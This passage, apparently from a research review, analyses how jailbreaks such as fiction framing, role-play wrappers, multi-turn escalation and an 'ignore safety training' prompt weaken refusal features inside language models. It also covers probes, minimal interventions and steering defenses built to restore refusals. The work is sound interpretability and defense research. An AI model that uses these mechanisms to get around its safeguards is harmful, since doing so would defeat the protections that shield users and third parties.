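In one Gemma example, most of the effect came from a single word that presented the request as fiction. Suppressing the harm features as well lowered the refusal features considerably further before that word, but had much less added effect after it. Yeo and colleagues take this to mean that some words affect refusal features much as suppressing harm features does. A simpler possibility is that the refusal features had little activity left by then. In Llama, the words with the largest effects were harder to interpret.

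### A probe that predicts refusal

Yeo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, or probes, to separate plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones. One used only the refusal features and another used the full activations. The test set combined new plain harmful requests with disguised harmful requests that had jailbroken the model. The table shows each probe's accuracy.

| Probe | Gemma: plain | Gemma: disguised | Gemma: average | Llama: plain | Llama: disguised | Llama: average |
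|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The researchers tested whether a probe could pick out the refusal signal, which should be missing when a jailbreak works, so the correct label for a disguised harmful request was "harmless". The sparse probe's far better scores on jailbreaks therefore reflect how well it predicts that the model will refuse, rather than how well it detects harm.

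A developer who wants to catch jailbreaks would instead need to label the disguised requests harmful. With that label, the dense probe on Llama classified 97% of them correctly and the sparse probe 34%. The dense probe's result would fit the finding that Llama's harm features barely fall. However, a random baseline produced almost the same split in Llama, so the dense probe may label most unfamiliar text harmful. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests written in the disguised style, and the dense probe's error rate on those would show whether it does.

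### The smallest change that restores a refusal

An average can hide differences between jailbreaks, since one may weaken a harm feature while another strengthens a harmless one. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) try to explain each jailbreak separately. They take a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that works, then look for the fewest internal changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak too.

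Their method, LOCA, makes each change at one token and along one SAE feature's direction. Let $x$ be the activation at a token of the jailbreak, $x^*$ the activation at a matching token of the plain request, and $d$ the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The changed activation is

$$x' = x + \big(d \cdot (x^* - x)\big)\, d$$

If the plain request's activation has a component of 5 along a harmful-request feature's direction and the jailbreak's has 1, the change adds 4 in that direction and affects nothing at right angles to it. Because these values come from a real prompt, the method avoids the extreme strengths that many steering experiments use.

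LOCA uses gradients to estimate which feature to change, and at which token, to bring the probabilities of the first word closest to those for the plain request. It makes that change and recalculates the estimates before choosing the next one, because features interact and the best second change depends on the first. In Gemma-2-2B, the method did worse when Kumar and Ahuja ranked all the changes once at the start, and worse still when they averaged the gradients over tokens.

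They tested it on attacks from 35 jailbreak methods, allowing up to 20 changes. The number needed depended on the model and the layer where they made the changes.

| Model | Average number of changes | Where the method worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | By layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | By layer 10 |

Adapted versions of the searches by Lee and colleagues and by Yeo and colleagues usually failed to restore the refusal even after 20 changes, so not just any 20 plausible changes would restore it. The comparison is less fair as a test of the earlier methods, which both groups designed to steer at every token. The adapted version of Yeo and colleagues' search also appears to omit their filter for features close to the refusal direction, a filter that was essential to the original search's success.

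In one example, a role-play attack got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at a middle layer restored the refusal. One raised a harmful-request feature on a formatting token just before the reply, and the other lowered a feature for requests to write code, on a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack both weakened the signal of harm and made the request look like an ordinary programming task.

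At an earlier layer, the same jailbreak took five changes, which were harder to interpret. Most lowered features for ordinary, harmless text. The first involved a feature with no clear pattern, and the last raised a feature for harmless questions, which should make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that last feature. Another possible explanation is that feature directions overlap, so changing the activation along one also changes what several other features contribute. The chosen feature's label may then describe only a small part of the change.

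A change can restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did. The plain request and the jailbreak differ in length and structure, so LOCA stretches or shortens the plain request to pair its tokens with the jailbreak's. When Kumar and Ahuja paired the request tokens at random instead, the method worked about as well. They suspect that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, some of the changes may work by adding that signal where the attack never removed it.

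LOCA also depends on the first word of the reply. In 10% of Llama's pairs and 5.5% of Gemma-2's, the refusal and the jailbroken reply began with the same word, for instance because the attack asked for a heading starting with the Roman numeral "I", which matches the "I" of a refusal. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in these pairs. Kumar and Ahuja also ran the HarmBench classifier on complete replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again prevented more of them than the two earlier methods.

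### One request with and without its wrapper

Many jailbreaks are wrapper attacks, which embed an unchanged request in a template such as a role-play scenario. Researchers can therefore compare the same words with and without the template. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to build a defense called CC-Delta.

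For each feature $i$, they average its strength over the words of the request, once with the request alone and once inside the wrapper, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{alone}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{wrapped})$$

CC-Delta uses a statistical test to select features that shift consistently in one direction across many pairs. It discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the style of the templates. While the model writes its reply, CC-Delta adds back the average shift for the highest-ranked features.

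A common alternative, contrastive activation addition, adds the difference between average activations directly, without an SAE. The two are more alike than they seem. The decoder of an SAE is linear, so, as Assogba and colleagues show, CC-Delta amounts to adding a single fixed vector to every activation it steers:

$$v = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $S$ contained every feature, $v$ would be the dense difference computed on the same tokens, apart from the SAE's error. Dense steering with the right vector could therefore do anything sparse steering can. The SAE provides a way to decide which parts of the difference to keep.

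For example, suppose a wrapper lowers a harmful-request feature from 3 to 1 and raises a screenplay-formatting feature from 0 to 4. Steering with the dense difference would add 2 units of the harmful-request direction and subtract 4 of the formatting direction. If the formatting feature fails the statistical test, CC-Delta adds only the harmful-request part.

Assogba and colleagues tested the defense, CC-Delta, on four chat models and thirteen attacks. They selected the features using only five wrapper attacks. The other eight were one more wrapper, six attacks that rephrase the request, and one that uses another language model to refine the prompt over several attempts. CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than the dense alternative in all four models, and its advantage held on the attacks not used for selection. They also compared how well the two methods preserved each model's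 knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. CC-Delta did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

This is fairly good evidence that SAE features can isolate a useful part of the difference. In Llama, the balance between safety and usefulness got worse when the researchers dropped either the statistical selection or the restriction to matching words. Dropping both made the model safe but nearly useless. Applying the restriction to dense steering didn't help, and safety stopped improving as the steering got stronger. However, CC-Delta has more chances to find a good compromise because it has two settings to adjust, the number of features and the steering strength, while dense steering has one.

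As CC-Delta increased safety, instruction-following declined steadily in every model. Latent adversarial training, which retrains the model to withstand internal disturbances, reached higher maximum safety than CC-Delta in three of the four models. But Assogba and colleagues used more training data for it, and its strength can't be adjusted after training.

Raising refusal features should help against almost any attack, whether the attack lowers those features or only outweighs them. The defense's success on new attacks is therefore only weak evidence for Ball and colleagues' proposal that jailbreaks share a mechanism.

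CC-Delta needed tens to hundreds of features for an effective defense, but LOCA needed only about six changes in Llama. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because LOCA chooses new changes for each prompt and places them at the most influential tokens, while CC-Delta uses one fixed set for every request and attack. A few changes can be enough for each jailbreak even if no small set works for all of them.

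### Do jailbreaks reroute the computation?

The work so far treats a jailbreak as a change in how strongly features fire. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) argue that the path between features matters instead. On their account, successful attacks bypass the safety features but leave them active.

Researchers built attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat. Each pair had a harmless "clean" prompt and an attack. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. They then checked whether four measures of the difference between the two graphs in each pair were correlated with the attack's success.

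| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.21 | 0.264 |
| Newly active features | 0.16 | 0.389 |
| Suppressed features | −0.13 | 0.503 |

Only path rerouting had a clear correlation with success, and the number of suppressed features had none. The graph study and Yeo and colleagues use "suppressed" for different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict theirs. Yeo and colleagues compared a disguised harmful request with a plain harmful request, which activates refusal features. The clean prompts in the graph study are harmless and often about an unrelated topic. For example, one pair consists of a request to explain photosynthesis and an instruction to ignore safety training.

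Refusal features should be mostly inactive on a harmless prompt, so an attack can't suppress them relative to that prompt. The measure instead counts the loss of features related to the clean prompt's topic. When Wagle and colleagues examined a failed attack added to a cake request, they concluded that the suppressed features had to do with recipes. The missing correlation is therefore no evidence against the suppression of refusal features.

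The rerouting measure has a different problem. It takes the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph, multiplies the edges along each to get its strength $P$, and compares this with the strength $P'$ of the same path in the attack graph:

$$R = \frac{|P' - P|}{P}$$

A path that disappears scores 1 by this formula, and a path scores higher only if it more than doubles in strength or changes sign. Three of the four successful attacks had average scores above 1, from 1.14 to 1.49, so they can't have succeeded simply by making the original paths disappear. The formula leaves out paths that exist only in the attack graph, the ones an attack would use to bypass a safety feature.

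Wagle and colleagues later ran the same analysis on 500 more pairs, in which the clean prompt and the attack were about unrelated topics. This time 42 attacks succeeded, enough for a much better test. But the two graphs in each pair had almost no features in common, and every pair received a rerouting score of exactly zero. The researchers explain that their software compares only paths that appear in both graphs and returns zero if there are none, so a complete change of path gets the same score as no change. They treat the result as a limit of the measure. Because every pair has the same score, no correlation can be calculated, and the larger experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the first result.

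The original correlation is also fragile. It comes almost entirely from attacks that move step by step from a harmless subject to a harmful one. Among ten such prompts, the correlation was 0.87, but only three succeeded. All the attacks that directly told the model to ignore its rules or adopt a persona failed, so they can't show whether rerouting matters for those types of attack.

The main graphs covered only the first six of the model's 32 layers. When Wagle and colleagues extended them to sixteen, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. Pairs' scores in the shorter and longer graphs were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). The researchers blame poor transcoders in the added layers, but two of the original six transcoders were also poor, explaining only 21% and 44% of the variance.

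With only four successes, the result also depends heavily on how the researchers classified each reply, and moving even one or two to the other group could change the correlation considerably. In the two successes they describe in detail, the reply opens with wording that could easily lead into a refusal. They generated only ten tokens in the experiment, although they report that the longer replies went on to give technical content.

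Finally, Wagle and colleagues tried to block the four successful attacks by ablating the three most active new features in each. All four still worked. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is spread over many features, which is possible, since the three features made up only about 15% of the new activity. But activity is a poor guide to causal effect, so the ablation could also have failed because it removed the wrong features.

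### Suppression and competition

Rerouting and suppression could both occur in the same jailbreak. If an attack draws attention away from the harmful words, the signal travels along different paths and the refusal features receive less of it. The two accounts differ only when the refusal features stay strong and the model complies anyway.

Llama may be partly such a case. Its refusal features lost 40% of their activity in successful jailbreaks. Suppose these features push toward "I" with a strength of 10 on the plain request, and everything else pushes toward "Here" with a strength of 7. A 40% fall reduces the push toward "I" to 6, and the model complies. If the push toward "Here" were only 5, the model would still refuse after the same fall, and the attack would also have to strengthen the push toward "Here". The firearms example looks like this second situation, because restoring the refusal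 took both a stronger harmful-request feature and a weaker coding feature. The 40% is an average, though, and the few features that matter most could have fallen much further.

Earlier work without sparse features also suggests that models often still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which this happened in 90% of successful cases. The suffix attacks fit this pattern, as do Llama's results on reworded requests. Gemma's results fit it less well, and the acrostic doesn't fit it until Claude has begun to reply. The type of attack and the model both seem to matter, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover all jailbreaks.

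Attribution graphs could still help to separate suppression from competition if researchers traced the same harmful request twice, once asked plainly and once disguised. They could then compare the harm features, their edges to the refusal features, and the competing edges to the first word of a compliant answer. If the attack works by suppression, the edges into the refusal features should shrink in the disguised version. Competition should instead leave those edges about the same and strengthen the edges to the compliant answer.

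## How faithful the features and graphs are

Comparing the edges in two graphs helps explain a jailbreak only if the features and edges match what the model computes. A dictionary may lack features that the model uses, or divide the model's activity differently than the model does. Even with good features, a graph can leave out the part of the computation that decided the outcome.

### What the reconstruction misses

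Training a sparse autoencoder minimizes the squared reconstruction error averaged over all tokens, so failing to reconstruct a rare concept adds little to the loss, even if that concept determines the model's output when it occurs.

Suppose that leaving out a harmful-request feature causes a squared error of 25 on one token in 10,000, an average of 0.0025 per token. Leaving out a feature for a common phrase might cause a squared error of only 1, but on one token in ten, so the average is 0.1, or forty times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of these features, training will favor the one for the common phrase.

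Errors also tend to be large on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to anything in the request. The trace of the spelled-out request also ended mostly in error nodes. Many jailbreaks rely on odd spelling or formatting, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts researchers most want to explain.

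### Dictionaries trained on different text

If SAEs are likely to miss rare concepts, the text used to train an SAE should affect which refusal features it contains. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from The Pile, which is mostly ordinary text, and the other from a large collection of chatbot conversations.

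They then used each SAE to reconstruct the model's activations on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and calculated a refusal direction from the reconstructions. The direction from the chat-trained SAE was much closer to the true one. A single feature from the chat-trained SAE also approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE.

The features also had different meanings. In the chat-trained SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile-trained SAE fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". In the proposed chain, the first would be something like a harmful-request or refusal feature and the second a harm feature, although both came from the same layer of the same model. Removing the chat-trained feature's direction reduced refusals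 slightly more than removing the refusal direction did, while removing the Pile-trained feature's direction was less effective. The researchers did not measure side effects on the model's general abilities.

Qwen's chat model had already learned to refuse, but the researchers found no clear refusal feature among those they examined in the SAE trained on the Pile. The choice of training text could also explain why Lindsey and colleagues found so few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text.

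The problem barely showed in standard quality scores. On chat text, the two SAEs recovered 96.2% and 95.1% of the model's predictive performance. The baseline for these percentages is the model with its activations replaced by zeros, which ruins its predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well. But inserting even the chat-trained SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.39, roughly equivalent to choosing among 1.5 times as many plausible next tokens.

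Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset. The refusal direction is also an imperfect standard for judging an SAE, because Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions in the same model. An SAE that recovers one of them might still miss what distinguishes the others.

### From base models to chat models

Many refusal studies apply SAEs trained on a base model to its chat version. In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane and colleagues found that this works fairly well in Mistral-7B. The chat model's prediction loss was 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with one trained on the chat model, and 1.80 with one trained on the base model.

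There were two exceptions. The SAEs failed on unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at special tokens such as the marker that opens every input. These errors spread to later computations. The SAEs also did not transfer at all in the first version of Gemma 2B, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* likewise reports that whether SAEs transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning.

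How well an SAE recovers the refusal direction seems to depend more on the text used to train it than on whether the activations come from the base or chat model. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on base-model activations from chat text recovered the direction better than one trained on chat-model activations from The Pile. But Qwen may be a favorable case for transferring SAEs between base and chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of six models and found that SAEs transferred with the least loss in the two Qwen2.5 models. They attribute this to the many conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models.

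Newer sets of dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, include some trained on chat versions. This removes the mismatch between models. Yeo and colleagues got better results after retraining their SAEs on conversations, which suggests that using chat-trained dictionaries should help with refusal. But their training data may still contain few harmful requests, so they won't necessarily have good refusal features.

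An SAE's feature labels may not carry over from a base model to its chat version, even when the SAE itself transfers well. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same text and examined the roughly 13–17% of tokens where their activations differed most. The base SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations on these tokens, but with largely different features. Only 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features fire. If so, a label based on what activates a feature in the base model may be wrong for the chat model.

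### Could random directions do as well?

Galichin and colleagues also looked for feature drift in refusal, using Gemma-2-2B. They took the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the chat model and combined their directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length.

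Yet removing this partial direction lowered the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, about as much as removing the full refusal direction. Adding it to harmless prompts made the model refuse about half the time. Features chosen by their activity in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.34 and much weaker effects. The researchers conclude that the drifted features mediate refusal.

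Another possibility is that any direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 would work, whatever its features represent. Random directions could reach that level. The SAE had 65,536 features, and the model's activations have 2,304 dimensions. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the refusal direction, positive or negative. But the closest 64 out of 65,536 would have similarities of around 0.07. If $c_i$ is the similarity of direction $i$, and the directions are otherwise unrelated, the best combination reaches

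$$\cos \theta = \sqrt{\frac{S}{1 + S}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{64} c_i^2 \approx 64 \times 0.07^2 \approx 0.31$$

or about 0.49. Galichin and colleagues selected features by activity instead of closeness, so this isn't an exact comparison. The two criteria overlap, however, because features that point along the difference between harmful and harmless activations will usually be more active on harmful prompts.

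The calculation shows that a similarity of 0.51 is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, though they may still be. The steering experiment therefore needs a control with random directions of the same similarity. Yeo, Prakash and their colleagues used random controls, but these compare the chosen features with other features from the same dictionary. That comparison can show that the choice of features matters, but not that the dictionary is better than a random one.

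### Plain probes and SAE probes

A dictionary that captures the model's concepts should help detect them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained some probes on a few SAE features and others on the full activations, then tested both on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. They had expected the SAE probes to generalize better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

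The plain linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) similarly found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simple baselines on other classification tasks, even in conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data, mislabeled examples and rare categories. The companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

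The pattern may extend to refusals unrelated to harm. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined how well SAE features in Gemma 2 identify questions the model can answer. Probes on the residual stream beat individual features on the kind of question used to select those features, and the features transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

Members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent test. A probe can detect harmful intent using patterns that the model itself ignores, so its accuracy doesn't explain how the model refuses. Some SAE features could also take part in refusal even if they detect harmful intent poorly. Yeo and colleagues' sparse probe did better than a dense one on disguised requests, although it predicted whether the model would refuse, not whether the request was harmful.

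Comparing features with plain probes still matters for explaining jailbreaks. If a plain probe detects harm in a jailbreak that barely activates any harm feature, the information is present in the model's activations and the dictionary has failed to isolate it. Someone who looked only at the features would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had kept the model from representing the harm. Running a plain probe on the same activations could catch this mistake with little extra compute.

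### Split features and unstable dictionaries

A dictionary can also divide one concept among many features, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature promoted the word in only some of the contexts, and features became more specialized as the dictionary grew.

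A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for American cities might fire for every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Similarly, a weapons feature could fail to fire on "bomb" because a separate bomb feature covers it. A researcher who looked only at the weapons feature would think the model had not detected a weapon.

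Feature splitting can also make a jailbreak seem to suppress a feature when it has only changed which of several similar features is active. Suppose one feature represents bluntly worded harmful requests, another represents politely worded ones, and both write along the same direction. Rewording a blunt request politely could then turn off the first feature and turn on the second.

| | Plain request | Disguised request |
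|---|---|---|
| Feature for blunt wording | 4 | 0 |
| Feature for polite wording | 0 | 4 |
| Total along the shared direction | 4 | 4 |

A study that selected features using the plain request would report a 100% drop in their activity, even though later layers receive the same signal. This could explain some of the drops that Yeo and colleagues measured on disguised requests, especially in the harm features, which they chose separately for each prompt. The drops were smaller for failed jailbreaks, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since those attacks may have changed the wording less.

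How an SAE divides a concept into features also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

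To decide whether two SAEs share a feature, researchers pair up their features to maximize the average similarity within pairs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had earlier used this method on the small model Pythia-160M. The pairs fell into two groups, one with very similar directions and one with little similarity, so the 30% figure doesn't depend much on the similarity cutoff for counting a feature as shared.

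An explanation that names ten features would probably look different with another dictionary. If each feature had a 30% chance of reappearing, three would reappear on average. Features that matter for refusal may be more stable, and two dictionaries could describe the same activity in different but equally useful ways. Repeating a trace with a second dictionary would show which parts of the explanation hold up. This would be most informative for the bomb-making features in the acrostic case, because the account of late recognition depends on when those features become active.

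### Why an exact match proves little

The added constants guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original model's output, so testing its faithfulness means checking whether the two models still agree after something changes.

In an invented example, an MLP contributes 10 toward a refusal on a harmful prompt. The transcoder predicts only 4, so the researchers add a constant of 6. They then weaken a harm feature in an earlier layer.

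| | Original MLP | Transcoder | Added constant | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Harm feature weakened | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The match is perfect on the original prompt, but the graph would predict that weakening the feature barely affects the refusal, when it actually removes most of the push toward refusing.

Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in their 18-layer research model and in its local replacement, then compared how each responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is close to the measured error, so the replacement's response was about the right size.

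Agreement got much worse over several layers, especially for the size of the response. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they froze the normalization denominators, which would otherwise limit the changes. For refusals, the drop in agreement makes a claim that one feature feeds another in a nearby layer more credible than a claim about a path from the first layers to the output. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but were slightly less faithful in this test, so lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary works the same way as the model.

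### What steering tests can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with the many steering experiments that agreed with the graphs. But those experiments are a much less demanding test, because they usually change a whole group of features at once and check only whether later features and outputs move in the expected direction.

The researchers also typically try the intervention over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect, which makes success more likely even for a feature with no special role. If an irrelevant feature had a 10% chance of producing a convincing effect in each of ten independent ranges, it would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of producing one in at least one of them. The real figure would be lower because neighboring ranges overlap, but control features should still go through the same search.

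Interventions as large as those in the Batkin and acrostic experiments may also make the model respond through routes that it never uses on ordinary prompts. Smaller changes would test the graph's edge weights as well as its connections. If an edge accounts for 30% of a later feature's input, halving the earlier feature should lower that input by about 15%.

Other ways of measuring faithfulness have similar weaknesses. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that common faithfulness scores for circuits change a lot with seemingly minor details of the ablation method.

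### Scores for two jailbreak graphs

*Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, by the AI agent security research group Zenity Labs, reports completeness and replacement scores for two prompts. One hides a politically sensitive question inside a document for Qwen3-4B, and the other is a successful multi-turn jailbreak of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
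| Qwen3-4B, sensitive question | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak | 0.87 | 0.60 |

In the Qwen graph, more than half of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, even though the completeness scores are high. Long paths could explain the gap, since a loss of 13% at each step leaves about 43% after six steps (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43). Zenity Labs used per-layer transcoders, which produce longer paths than cross-layer ones, so the low replacement scores don't necessarily mean that jailbreaks are harder to trace than ordinary text. Both scores were computed before pruning, which would lower them.

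The graphs Zenity Labs studied often had two parts with no clear connection between them. Early features matched words in the prompt, and late features promoted the reply. Such a graph can show which features pushed the model to refuse or comply, but not what in the prompt activated them. In the Gemma jailbreak, features related to security and illegal activity were active even though the model complied. This is useful to know, but an SAE could show it without a graph.

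### Why attention went where it did

Because attention is frozen, a graph can leave out the main step even when there are no errors. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it came just after the same word, "Aunt".

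In a jailbreak, attention may fail to select a dangerous word, and the graph then has no edge to show the failure. Tracing attention scores back to pairs of features can recover part of what the graph misses, as it did for the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and several attention heads may contribute to the selection, so no single head would explain it.

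### Why a feature stayed inactive

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so they can't directly show why a jailbroken model did not refuse. Claude's dictionary has tens of millions of features, nearly all of them inactive on any given token, so researchers can't examine each one.

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts, which narrows the search to features that are active on the plain request but not on the jailbreak. Although these features are off on the jailbreak, researchers can add them to its graph by hand and calculate their inputs.

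The inputs can distinguish between two explanations. Suppose a harmful-request feature has a threshold of 2.5. Its input is 4.0 on the plain request and 1.5 on the jailbreak in both of the following cases.

| | Input from harm features | Input from other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Jailbreak that hides the harm | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Jailbreak that inhibits the feature | 4.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

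The feature is off in both jailbreaks, but only its inputs show whether the model lacked evidence of harm or something else counteracted that evidence. Comparing the inputs is harder when attention has also changed, because part of the missing input may come from words the model no longer attends to.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for features that become active after a single ablation. This would find some inhibited features without a second prompt. However, ablation can also activate features by disturbing the model, as may have happened with many of Llama's dormant features, so the method would probably produce false positives.

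### Groups, labels and chosen cases

Researchers merge split features into supernodes based on their judgment of what the features have in common. In arithmetic, they can check that judgment by plotting a feature's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when labeling features from example texts alone. For instance, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

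No such complete set of cases exists for refusals, and the researchers expect labels to be even less reliable there. A supernode called "harmful request" may combine features that do different jobs at different layers. Supernodes also make it harder to compare prompts, because supernodes with the same name in two graphs can have few features in common.

The published cases are also selected, and they probably overrepresent prompts with small errors, short paths and little dependence on attention. Refusals, and especially jailbreaks, may fit this description less often than the published cases suggest. Lindsey and colleagues found about one in four of their graphs satisfying. That rate measures how often the method gave them useful insight, not how often its explanations were correct, so the share of correct explanations could be higher or lower.

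### Testing the method on a known mechanism

A more direct test is to apply the method to a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to "17" and has to complete the second year. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

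Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. They then varied the starting year and measured how much each influential feature directly promoted every possible ending.

Many of the features were relevant. Some responded to the larger of two numbers in ordinary text, and the strongest ones promoted later years. But they did not behave quite like the known neurons. The feature that contributed most to the ending "18" promoted numbers above 60 for almost any starting year, including 62 for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and a third only for 1711. The dictionary seems to have replaced a fairly general comparison with a mixture of broad tendencies and special cases.

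Some influential features had no clear counterpart in the earlier work. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activated most strongly on contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Hanna and colleagues may have missed this part of the mechanism, or the feature may be an artifact of the dictionary.

Goodfire sees the result as support for the method because the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments that the original study required. Goodfire's researchers selected features using one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many, and averaging over prompts might have produced a cleaner match. Goodfire's researchers also picked the clearest features by hand and measured their direct contributions to the output instead of steering them, so the study doesn't establish which features the model depends on.

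If the same thing happens with refusals, a graph could correctly identify features that are relevant to harm but make the mechanism look more specialized than it is. The "making a bomb" features in Claude, for example, might be one dictionary's special case of a broader response to dangerous instructions. It would help to trace requests about many kinds of weapons and check whether the same features recur.

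### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution graphs can accept most of these criticisms. If a graph is used only to generate hypotheses, it doesn't have to be complete or fully faithful, as long as some of those hypotheses pass tests that don't depend on the graph. The best example for refusal is the prediction that Claude would refuse even a harmless question about a bomb when the word "bomb" is spelled out.

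Using features for discovery also fits the negative results on probes. A plain probe works well when researchers already know what to look for, such as harmful intent, and have labeled examples of it. Features can reveal something nobody had thought to label. The DeepMind team saw discovery as one of the few areas where SAEs had succeeded, but had doubts here too, because they thought a really good method would have had more practical uses by then.

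The value of graphs as a source of hypotheses depends on how often those hypotheses are right and on whether methods that take less work would have produced them. The published cases don't show how often the hypotheses are right, because they leave out most of the failures. To test whether the graphs add anything to easier methods, one group of researchers could use a model's graphs to predict how it will respond to altered prompts, while another group uses only its replies to earlier prompts. If the graphs are useful, the first group should predict better, particularly where the model's behaviour is surprising.

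A correct prediction also doesn't confirm every part of the graph that suggested it. Claude's refusal of the harmless spelled-out question fits a graph in which the verb has little effect. It would fit equally well if Claude refused any question containing a dangerous word written in spaced letters, regardless of which features the dictionary showed.
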